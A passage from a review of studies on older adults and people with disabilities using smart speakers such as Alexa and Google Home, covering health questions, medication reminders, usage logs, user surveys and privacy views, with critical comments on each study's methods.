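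The wariness about reminders was reasonable. In a later deployment, a woman who used a recurring alarm for her medicines learned to say "turn off the alarm" to silence it once, because "cancel the alarm" deleted it and she had to set it again. Another participant received reminders with no indication of what they were for.

### How other deployments compare

The later study, *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone* (Tang, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026), lasted eight weeks and followed 13 people with an average age of 76 who lived alone in the American Midwest. The researchers installed an Echo Dot and a smart light bulb in each home, and the paper reports mainly on the interviews they held at the end.

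The largest deployment had 39 participants. *Using Smart Speaker Technology for Health and Well-being* reports how Rachel McCloud and colleagues placed speakers in a subsidised housing complex in Georgia for three months. Most participants had incomes below $15,000 a year. Seventeen had no internet at home, so the researchers paid for a connection or helped them get a cheap one.

In *Virtual Home Assistant Use and Perceptions of Usefulness by Older Adults*, Corbett, Combs and colleagues (2021) studied ten people with an average age of 75. Nine took part with a relative or neighbour who helped them, and both members of each pair received Amazon devices, some with screens, for 60 days.

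Two further studies are short conference abstracts. In *Exploring Use of Digital Home Assistants for Older Adults*, Kadylak, Malecki and colleagues (2021) followed seven residents of assisted and independent living for four months. In *A Voice-Interaction-Mediated Smart Home to Support Aging in Place*, Choi, Thompson and Demiris (2019) interviewed 19 older adults who tried a smart speaker for two months as part of a larger study of connected devices.

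| Study | Participants | Length | Contact and help after set-up | Health use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pradhan and colleagues | 7 with low technology use | 3 weeks | Printed commands, weekly interviews, evening calls | About 59 of 1,049 commands; 6 of 7 people |
| McCloud and colleagues | 39 with low incomes | 3 months | Weekly calls, workshops, newsletters | 21 of 38 people |
| Corbett and colleagues | 10 older adults, 9 supporters | 60 days | Further teaching after a week, then fortnightly calls | No separate count |
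| Kadylak and colleagues | 7 in assisted or independent living | 4 months | Monthly phone interviews | No count |
| Choi and colleagues | 19 who chose to try a speaker | 2 months | Three interviews | No count |
| Cuadra and colleagues | 5 living alone | 6 to 13 weeks | Phone and text support, three interviews | No separate count |
| Tang and colleagues | 13 living alone | 8 weeks | Printed commands, weekly check-ins | No count |

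In McCloud's study, 21 of 38 people (55%) remembered using the speaker for health at least once in three months. The comparable figure from Pradhan's logs is six of seven people (86%), not the 6% figure, which isn't a share of people. With only seven people in Pradhan's study, the difference between 55% and 86% could easily be due to chance. It could also be real, because more than half of McCloud's participants owned a smartphone and had another way to look things up.

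Participants in McCloud's study made little use of the speaker for health, even though the newsletters suggested health activities, such as asking how many calories a food contains. Nine of the 39 participants (23%) agreed that the speaker had helped with their health or nutrition, while 24 (62%) said it made it easier to get the information they needed. Notes from the weekly calls suggest that the speaker did not always give useful answers to calorie questions and similar ones.

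Corbett's participants had similar disappointments. One asked about the side effects of newly prescribed medicines and found that Alexa often could not provide them. Another tried to learn about opiates and concluded, "We had to know the right question to ask." Most of what participants wished Alexa could do was related to health. Kadylak's residents also wanted to use their devices to track nutrition, manage medicines and find health information, but had many difficulties using them.

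The clearest failure by a voice assistant is in Cuadra's study. Travis, a 67-year-old participant with type 2 diabetes, said he could not read or write, so spoken health information would be very useful to him. He easily answered the researchers' voice questionnaire about daily activities such as bathing and dressing. He then told Alexa that a blister on his foot had got worse and that his doctor had given him antibiotics, and asked how to help it heal. Alexa replied, "Sorry, I didn't get that." He tried twice more, got the same reply, and said he was not going to ask again.

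Foot wounds can become dangerous for people with diabetes, though Travis had already seen a doctor. His third attempt was a fairly short question about blisters, in line with most advice to users. He may have expected a conversation that Alexa could not continue, because the questionnaire he had just answered about his health was conversational. A language-model assistant would probably have answered him.

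In Kim's group sessions, health made up 39% of the interactions, compared with under 6% in the homes Pradhan studied. The groups were trying to think of things to ask a new device, whereas people at home also check the weather every morning and chat. One of Cuadra's participants, Maria, wished Alexa good morning or good night 121 times. Greetings like these lower the percentage of health questions without making those questions less important, so the number of health questions per person per week is more informative. At three a week, a person would have many more chances of being harmed by a wrong answer than the percentage suggests.

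### Novelty and learning

People often use a new device a lot at first because they are curious, then less as the curiosity fades. They also get better at using it, so they need fewer attempts to get what they want. Both reduce the number of commands, and it is hard to tell from a log which one caused a drop.

Pradhan's participants gave 418 commands in the first week, 351 in the second and 280 in the third. Music accounts for two-thirds of the fall, dropping from 100 commands to 8 even though the researchers had provided a free subscription. One man said he had at first been curious to see what Alexa could do. Pradhan and colleagues describe the search for information as consistent, which is true of its share of commands, at 35%, 34% and 36%. The number of information requests fell by almost a third, from 146 to 119 to 101. (The paper prints 109 for the last week, but only 101 fits its own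 percentage and total.)

The paper also reports an impossible value for its statistical test of the decline. The Friedman test ranks each person's weeks by use and checks whether the rankings agree. With seven people and three weeks, its value cannot exceed 14, but the paper reports 15.86. The average number of commands fell, but mainly because the three heaviest users cut back. Three of the lighter users hardly changed their use.

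Longer studies do not show a general collapse in use. In Corbett's study, use for information and entertainment stayed stable over eight weeks, while calls dropped off after the first two weeks. Cuadra and colleagues found that use rose for three people and fell for two between the first and second halves of each person's time with the device. Maria, one of the two whose use fell, had clearly not lost interest, since she still averaged 17 interactions a day and was afraid to unplug the device in case it never worked again.

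Learning to use a voice assistant can take longer than a short study lasts. By the third week, one of Pradhan's participants had learned "to not be wordy, go right to the topic", but two of the four people who had called the device "Alexis" on the first day still did. After eight weeks, 11 of Tang's 13 participants felt fully comfortable with Alexa or had begun to rely on it, but eight were frustrated by how exact their wording had to be. One had only got into using it in the last few weeks and thought people her age might need more time.

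People seem to learn selectively. In *Exploring integration and use of voice assistants with older adults over time*, Grigorovich, Harris and colleagues (2026) report that participants concentrated on features they liked, such as music, and worked out new ones by trial and error, often one at a time. Experience also helps people guess what else a device might do. In *From Our Lab to Their Homes* (2024), older adults who had lived with Alexa for a month could suggest practical new features by extending what they knew. A person who has only heard Alexa play music may never think to ask it about a medicine, but someone who gets two or three useless health answers in the first week may sensibly go back to music.

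### After a year

Upadhyay, Heung and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Exploration & Long-Term Use of Voice Assistants by Older Adults*, interviewed ten residents of an American assisted-living community, aged 70 to 86, who had used Alexa for at least a year. A start-up, Soundmind, had installed the devices, demonstrated them in person and written an add-on that announced meals and events. Each week, staff handed out a one-page flyer with new things to say to Alexa, and one man kept his on the wall above the speaker.

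All ten participants used Alexa at least twice a day, and one used it 15 to 20 times. They played music while shaving, checked spellings for the crossword and asked about facts they half remembered. Several found it good company during the pandemic, when they had to stay in their rooms. The novelty had worn off by then, so this is good evidence that some older people find a lasting use for a smart speaker.

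The University of Michigan says in *Alexa, set the alarm for me to take my medication* (2023), a press release about the study by Upadhyay and colleagues, that older adults use voice assistants more often with training and flyers. The study provides limited evidence that training is the reason, because it had no untrained comparison group and recruited people who were still using Alexa. Residents who had received the same flyers but stopped using the speaker were not eligible. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an earlier study in a long-term care community where, after a year, residents had limited their use of Alexa or abandoned it. Training may explain the difference between the two studies, but the choice of whom to interview could also explain much of it.

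The residents' accounts are modest evidence that the flyers helped. Six of the ten said they had learned from the flyers, and one said the flyers had helped her work out how to phrase questions. Flyers also suit people who forget commands, because they can read the words while speaking to the device. They are less useful to people who can't see well enough to read them.

The routines these residents described rarely involved health. The paper's summary of regular uses lists the time, weather, alarms, games, jokes, music, facts and the community's schedule, but not health. The press release takes its title from a medication alarm, but the alarms residents described were for waking up, naps and cooking. Three people wanted reminders but still did not know how to set them after at least a year. One of them was waiting to hear whether a growth removed from her back was cancerous, and wished Alexa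 could remind her when the day came to call her doctor, which it could already do.

### What the researchers' help does to the results

In most of these studies, researchers or a company got the device working, which was the hardest part. Gilda could use email, Google and Zoom, but it took almost a month to get her started because she could not find a place to plug in the speaker and a mobile hotspot. She turned out to have Wi-Fi already, and she finally connected the device under her desk with a researcher guiding her through two hour-long video calls. One of Tang's participants said she had become more confident because the researchers set up the Echo, and that she would probably have been very frustrated doing it herself.

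Moore, Farcas and Weibel (2023) studied older adults setting up commercial voice assistants and point out that some people turn to technicians or adult children for help. People with nobody to ask are more likely to need a device they can easily set up alone. A home deployment that starts with a researcher's visit cannot show how many of them would manage the setup themselves.

Help after the first day also changes the results. In McCloud's study, 12 of the 39 participants mentioned trouble asking questions during the early weekly calls. At a workshop, the researchers found that many were asking several things at once, pausing too long after the wake word or taking time to phrase the request politely. They then taught shorter wordings and sent out examples. They also gave additional speakers to five people who had trouble hearing the device, often over a noisy air conditioner. A buyer with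 the same problems but without this help would not know why Alexa kept failing.

Researchers also influence what people use the device for. After Pradhan's team introduced ten add-ons at the end of the first week, add-on commands rose from 1 to 71, then fell to 38. In Cuadra's study, 19% of all log entries came from the interviews, though the researchers excluded these from the trends. Regular calls asking people what they have done with Alexa, even automated calls, may also prompt them to use it.

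The calls may also affect how people feel. Tang's participants' average score on a loneliness questionnaire rose from 6.6 before the study to 7.9 afterwards, on a scale from 3 to 9 where higher scores mean less lonely. Yet 12 of the 13 said that Alexa had not changed their sense of social connection. They also had weekly check-ins and two visits from a research team, which might have improved their mood. Tang and colleagues do not claim that the device reduced loneliness, and the study could not have shown this because it had no comparison group.

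Printed prompts are the easiest help to copy at home, since a relative could write a dozen commands on a card. Weekly support is harder to replace, though some buyers have family who provide it, and six of Tang's participants had picked up new uses by watching younger relatives. Pradhan's participants seem to have needed little urgent help once their speakers were working, since only one phoned the researchers for help reconnecting a device. But they could save smaller questions for the weekly interview.

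Unlike many research participants, buyers, or someone close to them, wanted the device enough to pay for it. Pradhan and colleagues describe their study as "forced adoption". By contrast, Choi's participants had chosen to try a speaker, and most spoke well of it. In McCloud's study, 28 of the 39 participants kept their speakers, which they had not had to buy. But nine of those 28 also kept an internet connection that they had not had before the study, which is a sign that they valued the speaker.

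None of these deployments compared people who had support with people who did not, so they cannot show how much worse an unsupported buyer would do. A buyer with a patient grandchild to help might do about as well as the participants. Someone with no help and little computer experience would probably do worse, and might never get as far as asking a health question. Researchers could test part of this cheaply by setting up speakers for everyone and randomly choosing half to receive weekly calls.

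The results also come mainly from people who were able to learn. Corbett and colleagues excluded anyone with cognitive impairment, Tang's participants had to pass a screening test, and McCloud's team turned away six people over cognitive concerns.

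## Smart speakers in the homes of people with cognitive disabilities

Zubatiy and colleagues set up Google Home devices for older adults with mild cognitive impairment, a group that many home deployments exclude. The participants were enrolled in an American clinical programme with a care partner. The study ran in three ten-week rounds, the first with ten dyads, and included 26 dyads in total. They produced 9,328 interactions and gave 26 closing interviews. That is about 359 interactions per dyad, or about five a day if each took part in one round.

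The researchers set no tasks because they wanted to see how people would use the device unprompted. They also told participants not to reveal key personal details, which would have gone to Google. This was responsible advice, but anyone who followed it could hardly ask about their own illnesses and medicines, so the logs are a poor measure of how much health information these households wanted.

### Requests that somebody has to prepare

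The team sorted the requests into three levels, adapting a scheme from earlier research on smart speakers. Level 1 requests work out of the box, such as questions about the weather. Level 2 requests are personalised, such as setting a reminder or adding a calendar appointment. Level 3 requests use add-ons from other companies, such as games. The levels are a poor guide to how hard a request is to answer, since "Can I take garlic with my blood pressure pills?" would be level 1, the same as a question about the weather.

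People with cognitive impairment and their care partners mostly made level 1 requests, often for entertainment. Reminders and calendar entries are more useful to someone with a failing memory, but their use depended largely on the care partner. To set a reminder, a person has to realise that they need one, know the right time and give the command in a form the device accepts. Someone who forgets to take their tablets may well forget the command too, so care partners tended to take over.

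Care partners described relief when they got a reminder working, because they then had less supervising to do. But many of them were older adults themselves, and setting up the reminders added to their work. A person with the same impairment who lived alone would probably have been able to use the device only for music and weather reports.

### Asking whether the pill has been taken

Some of these dyads also took part in a medication study, *A Collaborative Approach to Support Medication Management in Older Adults* (Mathur, Dhodapkar and colleagues, 2022), which began with group discussions about how people kept track of their pills. One participant described taking a medicine when the phone alarm rang, then hearing from his wife that he had already taken it. Such an alarm can lead someone who doesn't remember taking a dose to take it again.

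The researchers therefore wrote a program for the Google Home that asked people by name whether they had taken their medication yet. It cheered if they said yes, offered to ask again later if they said no, and suggested checking the pillbox if they were unsure. Seven people with cognitive impairment, aged 62 to 85, tried it with their care partners for four weeks. The care partners were six spouses and a daughter.

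At first, people responded to only 84 of 476 medication check-ins (18%). Many replied that they would take the pill now, an answer the researchers had not planned for, so the device said it did not understand. The eight seconds of cheering and clapping also became tiresome for people who took several doses a day. The researchers cut the cheer to two seconds, gave people longer to reply, added "taking now" as an accepted answer and put four answer buttons on the device's screen. Each household then used the buttons for 20% to 35% of its interactions.

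Over the next 16 weeks, participants responded to 760 of 1,120 check-ins (68%). Part of the improvement came from the departure of two dyads, one of which had five check-ins a day and found them tiresome. Those two had received 196 of the first 476 check-ins and answered only about eight. The response rate of the five dyads who stayed still rose substantially, from 27% to 68%, but it is unclear how much of that gain came from the new design and how much from practice. All five wanted to keep the program and were still using it after about 55 weeks.

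The researchers had no way to check whether people who responded to the device had taken their pills. One participant said that when the doctor asks about medicines, "we always feel like we have to say yes whether we did or not". A device that cheers when people say "yes" may also encourage them to say it when they haven't taken their medicine.

The alerts to care partners had a similar weakness. After the redesign, care partners got a phone alert every time a check-in started, which showed only that the device had asked about the medicines. One wife, who was usually out at her husband's evening medication time, said the alert let her know that he had taken them. Mathur and colleagues suggest that check-ins may reduce double doses, which is plausible, but they did not count double doses.

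### What went wrong in 324 exchanges

*It feels like hard work trying to talk to it* (Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the 844 recorded interactions. In 324 of them (38%), the device's reply did not fit what the user expected or wanted. The researchers sorted these interactions into four types, often placing one under two or more.

| Type of breakdown | Number | Share of the 324 | Example |
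|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier exchanges | 220 | 68% | A wife asked if her husband had taken his morning medicines, and the device did not know how to help |
| Explanation | 139 | 43% | A man asked why the device was asking him now, and it repeated its question |
| Language | 126 | 39% | The device told a man to "try again" when he wanted a yes or no |
| Flow | 68 | 21% | A man said he would check with his wife, and the device offered to set a reminder |

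"Did I take my heart pill today?" may be the most useful question a person with memory loss can ask about medication. When one man asked it, the device could not look up his answer to the morning check-in, even if he had given one. It advised him to try again in different words, which was misleading because no wording would have worked.

When the device didn't understand them, people simplified their sentences, repeated themselves, reminded it of earlier conversations or asked someone else in the house. One man called the device "young lady", thanked it for trying to understand and offered to say it all again. Care partners did much of this work, and one described the device as "another thing I have to manage".

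Users also asked why they were getting a reminder, particularly when they thought they had already taken the pill. The device could not explain that it gave reminders at set times and had no evidence of whether they had taken the pill. Georgia Tech's *New Study Shows Explainability is a Must for Older Adults* describes later interviews with 23 older adults who live alone, which also found that people want explanations before they trust an assistant.

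Some participants in the medication study rarely questioned a check-in because they assumed the device was right. They may have been at greater risk than those who argued with it. Someone who understands "Have you taken it yet?" as a sign that a dose is due could take a second dose, which the researchers designed the check-in to prevent.

Reminders could also lapse without anyone noticing. The daughter in the study once told the device to remind her about medications an hour later every day, but it did so only that day.

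The researchers counted toward the 38% any reply that fell short of what the user expected, including some that were merely stiff or unnatural, so the figure is not a rate of medication errors. A stricter definition would give a lower figure. All the participants had used the device for at least a month before the study. Beginners might have had more trouble, or might have given up sooner and left fewer failures in the log.

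### Why a busy log can mean repeated failure

Zubatiy and colleagues at first judged each round by whether people used the device more than in the previous round, but they later distrusted this measure. Failed attempts also count as interactions, so a care partner who needs five attempts to set a reminder appears five times as engaged as one who succeeds on the first, even though both end up with the same reminder.

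The medication study has the same problem. The researchers calculated the response rate by dividing the number of logged interactions by the number of scheduled check-ins. But the breakdowns include questions that people asked on their own initiative, such as whether a husband had taken his blood pressure pill. If the 844 interactions include such questions, the 68% response rate is too high, and some of the excess comes from failed exchanges. Excluding all 324 breakdowns leaves 520 trouble-free exchanges for 1,596 scheduled check-ins, about one for every three.

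Usage counts can also miss benefits. If a wife sets up every reminder and her husband only listens, the log records no use by him, even though the device is helping him. The team has had the same problem with Robin, its newer assistant built on a language model, because people can benefit from its check-ins without replying.

Zubatiy and colleagues now recommend giving more weight to what participants say than to usage figures. They are right to distrust raw counts, but interviews have weaknesses too. Masina's participants, for example, rated the Google Home very highly despite many failed attempts. Usage logs are more useful when they record whether each request worked and whether the person had to repeat it. This takes much more effort than counting requests, but one researcher in Italy did it for nine months.

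### Nine months with Alexa

Senette (2026), in *Interacting with Alexa*, followed an Italian woman with Down syndrome who had an Amazon Echo Pop, a small speaker without a screen, at home. Down syndrome is the most common genetic cause of intellectual disability and often makes a person's speech harder to understand. She had already tried using a tablet to find music and information but gave it up because she found the menus and icons frustrating. She went back to an MP3 player, which was easy to use but held only the songs someone had loaded onto it.

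Senette collected Alexa's logs and audio recordings, along with dated notes on what happened in the home. Most months had 600 to 850 interactions, or roughly 20 to 28 a day. The device was off throughout August 2025, and use was highest in September, when it was back on. Most requests were for music or to control the device, for example to change the volume. Use peaked between six and seven in the evening.

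One woman used the device four or five times as much as the average household in the study by Zubatiy's team, which was a success by the measure that team first used. But in Senette's coding, 49.3% of her two-word commands failed, compared with no more than about 41% of her short phrases and full sentences. The usual advice to keep commands short would not have helped her much if she had cut them to two words.

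Some failures had little to do with her speech. She did not use the word "stop", but "basta" often worked instead. She had no substitute for "notification", and commands that needed it usually failed. She also liked her music loud, so Alexa sometimes did not detect her request to stop it. At first she had trouble with the wake word and said "Alessa", but she seems to have realised that she didn't need to pronounce it perfectly, and she became more fluent.

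Retries after a failed request fell from about 20% in the early months to under 10% by the end. More requests may have worked the first time, or she may have stopped trying again when they failed. Her average outcome score also rose over the period, which gives the first explanation some support, but that trend is based on only nine monthly averages and the rise was uneven.

As she grew more confident, she ran into a new problem with follow-up questions. She might ask what was on television that evening and then why a certain programme was not listed. The command-based Alexa treated the second question as a new request and said it did not understand. This problem would be easy to miss in a study lasting a week or two, because people have to be comfortable with a device before they try to hold a conversation with it.

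The woman in Senette's study came to call the speaker "my Alexa" and worried that relatives who used it would change how it behaved. Social exchanges, including greetings and saying goodnight, made up 10% to 16% of her interactions each month. Requests for information made up only a small share. Their success rate was high, but a request counted as successful if Alexa did what she wanted, so the rate does not show how often its answers were correct. Senette does not report how many questions were about health.

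### 270 reminders out of 270

Without being asked, Alexa prompted the woman by name to take her medication, put on her glasses before going out or go to the bathroom. She often answered aloud and then did the task. Senette reports that she completed the task after 1,280 of 1,350 prompts (95%) and took her medication after all 270 medication reminders. Before Alexa, when her caregiver usually reminded her, she took her medication an estimated 50% of the time.

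If the count of 270 reminders is accurate, a miss rate much above 1% is unlikely for this woman under the same conditions, since there were no misses. The main doubts are about how Senette obtained the two figures and what, other than chance, might explain the difference between them.

The 50% figure is an estimate, not based on a daily record. People may exaggerate how bad a frustrating period was, and an error of 20 points in either direction would not be surprising. The 100% figure comes from observation in the home, and the paper does not describe a pill count or electronic pillbox to confirm it. The totals for medication reminders and for all prompts exactly match a schedule of one medication reminder and five prompts in all per day for nine 30-day months, so they may be the number of prompts planned, with no allowance for days away or internet failures.

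Senette acknowledges that her prolonged access to the home could have introduced bias. She designed the study and collected and analysed the data alone, and she did not explain how she gained this access, to protect the participant's identity. The woman and her caregiver may have been more careful because they knew someone was keeping track. The caregiver may also have stepped in on days when the reminder alone would not have been enough.

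The study had one participant and no control, so it cannot rule these explanations out. Researchers who study a single person often withdraw the help for a time to see whether the behaviour reverts. The month without Alexa could have served as this test, but the paper gives no medication figures for August.

A real improvement still seems likely, because the reminders came at the right time, used her name and did not depend on a busy caregiver. Even if she actually took only 85% of her doses, that would be a worthwhile improvement over 50%. But she is one person who liked the device and had support at home.

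A reminder is also a much easier task for the device than a health question, because it only has to play a stored sentence at a set time. The user does not need to say the wake word, finish speaking before the device interrupts or pronounce the name of a drug, and the device does not need to find or compose an answer. Most of the failures in the audits and laboratory studies happened at these stages. The 270 successful reminders therefore do not show whether Alexa could have told this woman if her medicine was safe with garlic.

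Reminders carry a different risk, because they are only as accurate as the information someone has entered. If a doctor stops a medicine and nobody changes the schedule, the device will keep prompting the person to take it. Participants in the American study told the Google Home about changes to their routines, but the program could not use what they said.

### Other home studies

Smith's trial in Welsh supported housing included far more people with intellectual disability than Senette's study, but it measured how clearly they spoke, not what they used the speakers for. Senette also describes a project in which Alexa guided autistic children through cleaning their teeth at home. As with the medication reminders, users mostly followed the device's prompts. A 2025 review that she cites found 43 studies of voice technology for people with Down syndrome, most of them small tests of prototypes,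 often with children.

*Feasibility and Usage of a Virtual Assistant Device* reports that homebound older adults with cognitive impairment became more accepting of the technology and enjoyed using it to play music, set reminders and listen to spiritual content. The paper also links the device to better memory, less depression and faster walking, though it offered no specific health programme. Music might improve someone's mood, but it is hard to see why a voice assistant would make people walk faster. Familiarity with the tests or extra attention from the researchers could account for some of these gains.

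A newer trial may show whether people with mild cognitive impairment can learn to use personalised functions themselves. BiotechHunter's *Voice Technology-Based Self-Management Intervention* describes a plan to give 20 of them an Echo Show and a Fitbit activity tracker. Each participant chooses three tasks from a list, learns the basics of Alexa and has a home visit a week later to work on those tasks. The trial was due to finish in June 2026.

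## What users say in surveys, reviews and interviews

Home studies are small because someone has to visit each participant. Reviews and surveys reach more people, including buyers who have had no contact with researchers, but they cover only what people choose to say about their devices.

Pradhan, Mehta and Findlater (2018), in *Accessibility came by accident*, collected about 61,600 Amazon reviews of three Echo speakers and searched them for 108 words connected with disability, such as "wheelchair", "stroke" and "blind". They dropped irrelevant matches and reviews whose writers only imagined a disabled user, which left 346 reviews. About 38% of these mentioned a visual impairment, 31% a motor impairment and 14% a speech impairment.

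The tone was positive in 86% of the reviews and negative in 12%, and the average rating was 4.5 stars out of 5. Two-thirds of the reviews came from someone other than the disabled user, usually a son, daughter or spouse. People writing about someone else gave slightly lower ratings than disabled reviewers did (4.3 stars compared with 4.6), even though some may have been reviewing a present they had chosen. Of the 202 reviews that said how the user got the device, 160 described a gift.

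Reviewers also mostly praised speech recognition. Of the 31 reviews that discussed how well the device understood someone with a speech impairment, 23 contained praise and 10 mentioned difficulties. One reviewer wrote that Alexa understood them when most people could not. These reviews are hard to reconcile with the tests on recordings, in which recognisers got half or more of the words wrong when dysarthria was severe.

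The most likely explanation is a bias in who writes reviews. People whose speech Alexa cannot recognise may never buy a device, or may stop using it without writing a review. The keyword search may have added to the bias, because it would miss a review from a daughter who complained that Alexa never understands her mother but did not say why. So the 86% is not a success rate among disabled buyers, and nobody can calculate one from reviews.

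Reviews are a better source for finding uses that researchers had not thought of. Seven described using the speaker to practise speech. One described a person with dementia who sometimes forgot how to dial a phone but could ask Alexa to call their partner. A carer was relieved that Alexa could give the time all day and "never get annoyed". The reviews rarely mentioned health information, though five mentioned the timing of medicines.

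Pradhan, Mehta and Findlater also interviewed 16 blind or visually impaired owners. All of them found their speakers useful, and 14 used them several times a day. The speakers had replaced talking clocks, talking calculators and braille timers, some of which are expensive. But 13 of the 16 had bought the device themselves, so the interviews have much the same bias as the reviews.

### Three surveys

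A survey can at least count people who own a voice assistant but do not use it. For *Attitudes Toward the Use of Voice-Assisted Technologies Among People With Parkinson Disease* (Duffy, Synnott and colleagues, 2021), the charity Parkinson's UK emailed a questionnaire to its research network in 2019, and 290 people with the disease completed it. Of these, 205 had a voice assistant on a speaker, phone or other device, and 166 of them had used it.

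Among the users, 52 (31%) said the assistant helped them with their Parkinson's. Most of them were referring to dictation, which spares people with a tremor from typing. Seven practised their speech and four set medication reminders. The 31% therefore does not measure how many users got health information from the assistant. Of the 205 owners, 131 had asked for information of some kind, but Duffy and colleagues did not ask how much of it was about health.

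The assistant worked all or most of the time for 92 of the 166 users (55%), and 75 (45%) had to repeat themselves often, usually or always. A later paper by some of the same researchers says that most participants "rarely had to repeat themselves", but only 30 of the 166 chose "rarely" or "never". These results may be too favourable, because the invitation came by email and 94% of respondents used a computer, phone or tablet every day.

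*Speech and Language Practitioners' Experiences of Commercially Available Voice-Assisted Technology* (Kulkarni, Duffy and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 230 British professionals, nearly all practising speech and language therapists. Only 49 had used a voice assistant with clients. They described 57 cases, of which 28 involved everyday tasks such as reminders and messages, and 21 improving speech. The benefit they mentioned most often was greater independence.

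Of the 208 respondents who described barriers, 105 doubted that the devices would understand their clients. Most of the therapists had never tried one with a client, so many of these doubts were predictions, though they came from people whose job involves listening to impaired speech. The therapists were probably thinking of clients with severe difficulties, and the enthusiastic Amazon reviewers are unlikely to represent such clients, so both groups could be right about the people they know.

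Of the 181 therapists who had not tried the technology, 131 cited lack of opportunity, the main reason given. Some blamed poor Wi-Fi at work and the NHS's restrictions on computer systems. A patient who might benefit is therefore unlikely to hear about voice assistants from a professional. In the Parkinson's survey, only 6 of the 205 owners had got theirs on a health professional's recommendation.

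Rajan, Furgal and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Utility of Digital Voice Assistants for Primary Care Patients*, surveyed 218 patients at three University of Michigan clinics between 2019 and 2021. Their average age was 53, and 77 had a visual disability. Of these 77, 39% had never used a voice assistant, compared with 25% of the other patients. But among patients who did use one, 64% of those with a visual disability relied on it at least sometimes for everyday needs, compared with 33% of the others.

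This pattern makes sense if people with poor sight find an assistant hard to start using and hard to replace afterwards. Setting one up requires a phone app, and several visually impaired people in the Amazon reviews had trouble with it. The survey cannot confirm this explanation, because Rajan and colleagues did not ask non-users why they had not tried an assistant.

Asking questions was the most common use, reported by 114 of the 152 patients who had used an assistant. Visually impaired patients were less likely than others to have done this (40% compared with 60%), although the paper's discussion says they did it more often. Part of the gap exists because fewer of them had used an assistant at all, but among patients who had, the figures were still 66% and 80%.

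None of the three surveys recorded whether a representative sample of older people used an assistant for health questions. Rajan and colleagues cite an estimate that 62% of American adults have used a voice assistant, but that figure includes adults of all ages and use for any purpose.

### Owners who call it a toy

Most of this evidence leaves out people who stopped using their device. Trajkova and Martin-Hammond (2020) sought them out for *Alexa is a Toy*, holding eight focus groups with 38 residents of a retirement community with sites in Maryland, Virginia and Washington, D.C. The community had run an Echo programme for volunteers. Of the 36 residents who had had a device for at least a year, seven used it daily, 24 used it a little and five had stopped. The other two had never adopted one.

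The paper concludes that most participants became "non-users", but it counts limited use as a form of non-use. One participant asked Alexa for the weather every morning and sometimes for piano music, but said, "other than that, I don't use it". Many home studies would count this person as a daily user. Upadhyay and colleagues found heavier use after a year, but only among people recruited because they still used Alexa, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

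Participants lost interest mainly because they could not find anything important for the device to do, though they also had trouble with it. The group was well-off and educated, nearly half had a master's degree or more, and many were comfortable with a phone or tablet. One preferred an iPhone for the weather because it showed the days ahead. Another did not see why anyone should memorise a command for something they could see by tapping an iPad.

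A participant whose sight had failed felt differently. He could no longer see the clock or read the community's newsletter, so he asked Alexa for the time and the day's events. Others said they might want the device if their own sight declined. But learning the commands can take weeks or months, and people who wait may have worse memories by the time they start. One participant had joined the programme to become familiar with the Echo before needing it.

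Some residents thought that asking a machine to do things they could still do themselves would make them less independent. Others changed how they used the device to suit a husband or wife. One man's wife had the Echo moved out of the bedroom because she worried about privacy, and one woman turned hers on only when her husband was out. Another man used his less because the sound frightened his wife, who had an anxiety disorder. A man with hearing loss kept turning the volume up, and then down again for his wife. Accuracy tests would not detect these problems, and better speech recognition would not solve them.

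Sixteen residents mentioned using the assistant for music, ten for alarms, reminders and the time, and nine for the weather. Only two mentioned general knowledge, and health questions were not among the commonly mentioned uses.

### How a device that often fails can please its owner

New America's *When Alexa Can't Understand You* describes Sean Lewis, a motivational speaker with cerebral palsy. Before he got a phone with Google's assistant, he could not send emails or texts on his own. He is grateful for the assistant, although he often has to repeat himself once or twice before it understands him.

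His attitude is reasonable, because he compares the assistant with having to ask another person. Repetition also makes success more common than the failure rate suggests. In Masina's study, where participants rated a Google Home 9.4 out of 10, 58.5% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt had that chance of success regardless of what happened before, the chance of succeeding within three tries would be

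1 − (1 − 0.585)³ ≈ 0.93

Real attempts are not independent, because whatever makes the first one fail often makes the second fail too, so the true figure would be lower. But a device that fails four times in ten can still seem to its owner to be one that usually works after repeated attempts.

Self-report is the right way to find out whether a voice assistant is worth the trouble. Only Lewis can say how tiring the repetition is, or what it means to him to write to a friend without help. Trust and the burden on a carer who has to keep a reminder schedule up to date also have to be self-reported, because a log of commands records none of these things.

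Users are poor judges of accuracy because they can count only the failures they notice. One Amazon reviewer complained that Alexa did not know the answer to about 80% of their questions. That figure may not be right, but the reviewer could at least hear when Alexa failed to answer. A confident wrong answer about a medicine sounds the same as a right one, so a user who believes it will not report an error.

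Because language-model assistants refuse less often, users may report far fewer failures even if many of the answers are wrong. Higher satisfaction would show that the new assistants are more pleasant to use, but it would be weak evidence that their advice is safe.

Surveys sometimes measure how concerned users are about accuracy, but not how often the assistants are wrong. In the Michigan clinics, 49% of patients with a visual disability were moderately or highly concerned about the accuracy of an assistant's information, compared with 36% of other patients. Patients with a visual disability were also a little more likely to have no concern (22% compared with 16%). Perhaps people who depend on spoken answers have stronger opinions about them, whether positive or negative.

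### Who hears a health question

Answers about privacy vary with how researchers ask. Duffy and colleagues offered three choices, and of their 290 respondents, 163 were not concerned at all, 100 were slightly concerned and 27 were very concerned. They report that 91% had little or no concern, but it is also true that 44% were at least slightly concerned. Rajan and colleagues defined privacy for their respondents and used a five-point scale, and 48% were moderately or highly concerned. Concern among these respondents was generally not associated with less use, except that those who worried most about security used assistants less often.

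Whether users mention privacy may also depend on whether anyone asks them about it. The review *Voice Assistant Utilization among the Disability Community for Independent Living* compared 48 articles with 281 social media posts. Privacy was among the barriers in the articles, while the main barriers in the posts were limited functions and poor speech recognition.

People may say they have no privacy worries because they do not know where the device sends what they say. Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) explored this in *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* by interviewing the five older New Yorkers whose Echo Shows were part of the earlier home study. They did the interviews during the pandemic, so the findings concern the older version of Alexa.

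The researchers used the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting. Telling a doctor about a rash is normal, but the doctor telling your employer is not, even though the information is the same. The theory describes each movement by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the conditions attached. The researchers put these on cards and asked participants whether each combination was appropriate. The table shows how many of the five participants said yes, including some who hesitated or set conditions.

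| Information sent through Alexa | To an Amazon employee or contractor | To the participant's doctor |
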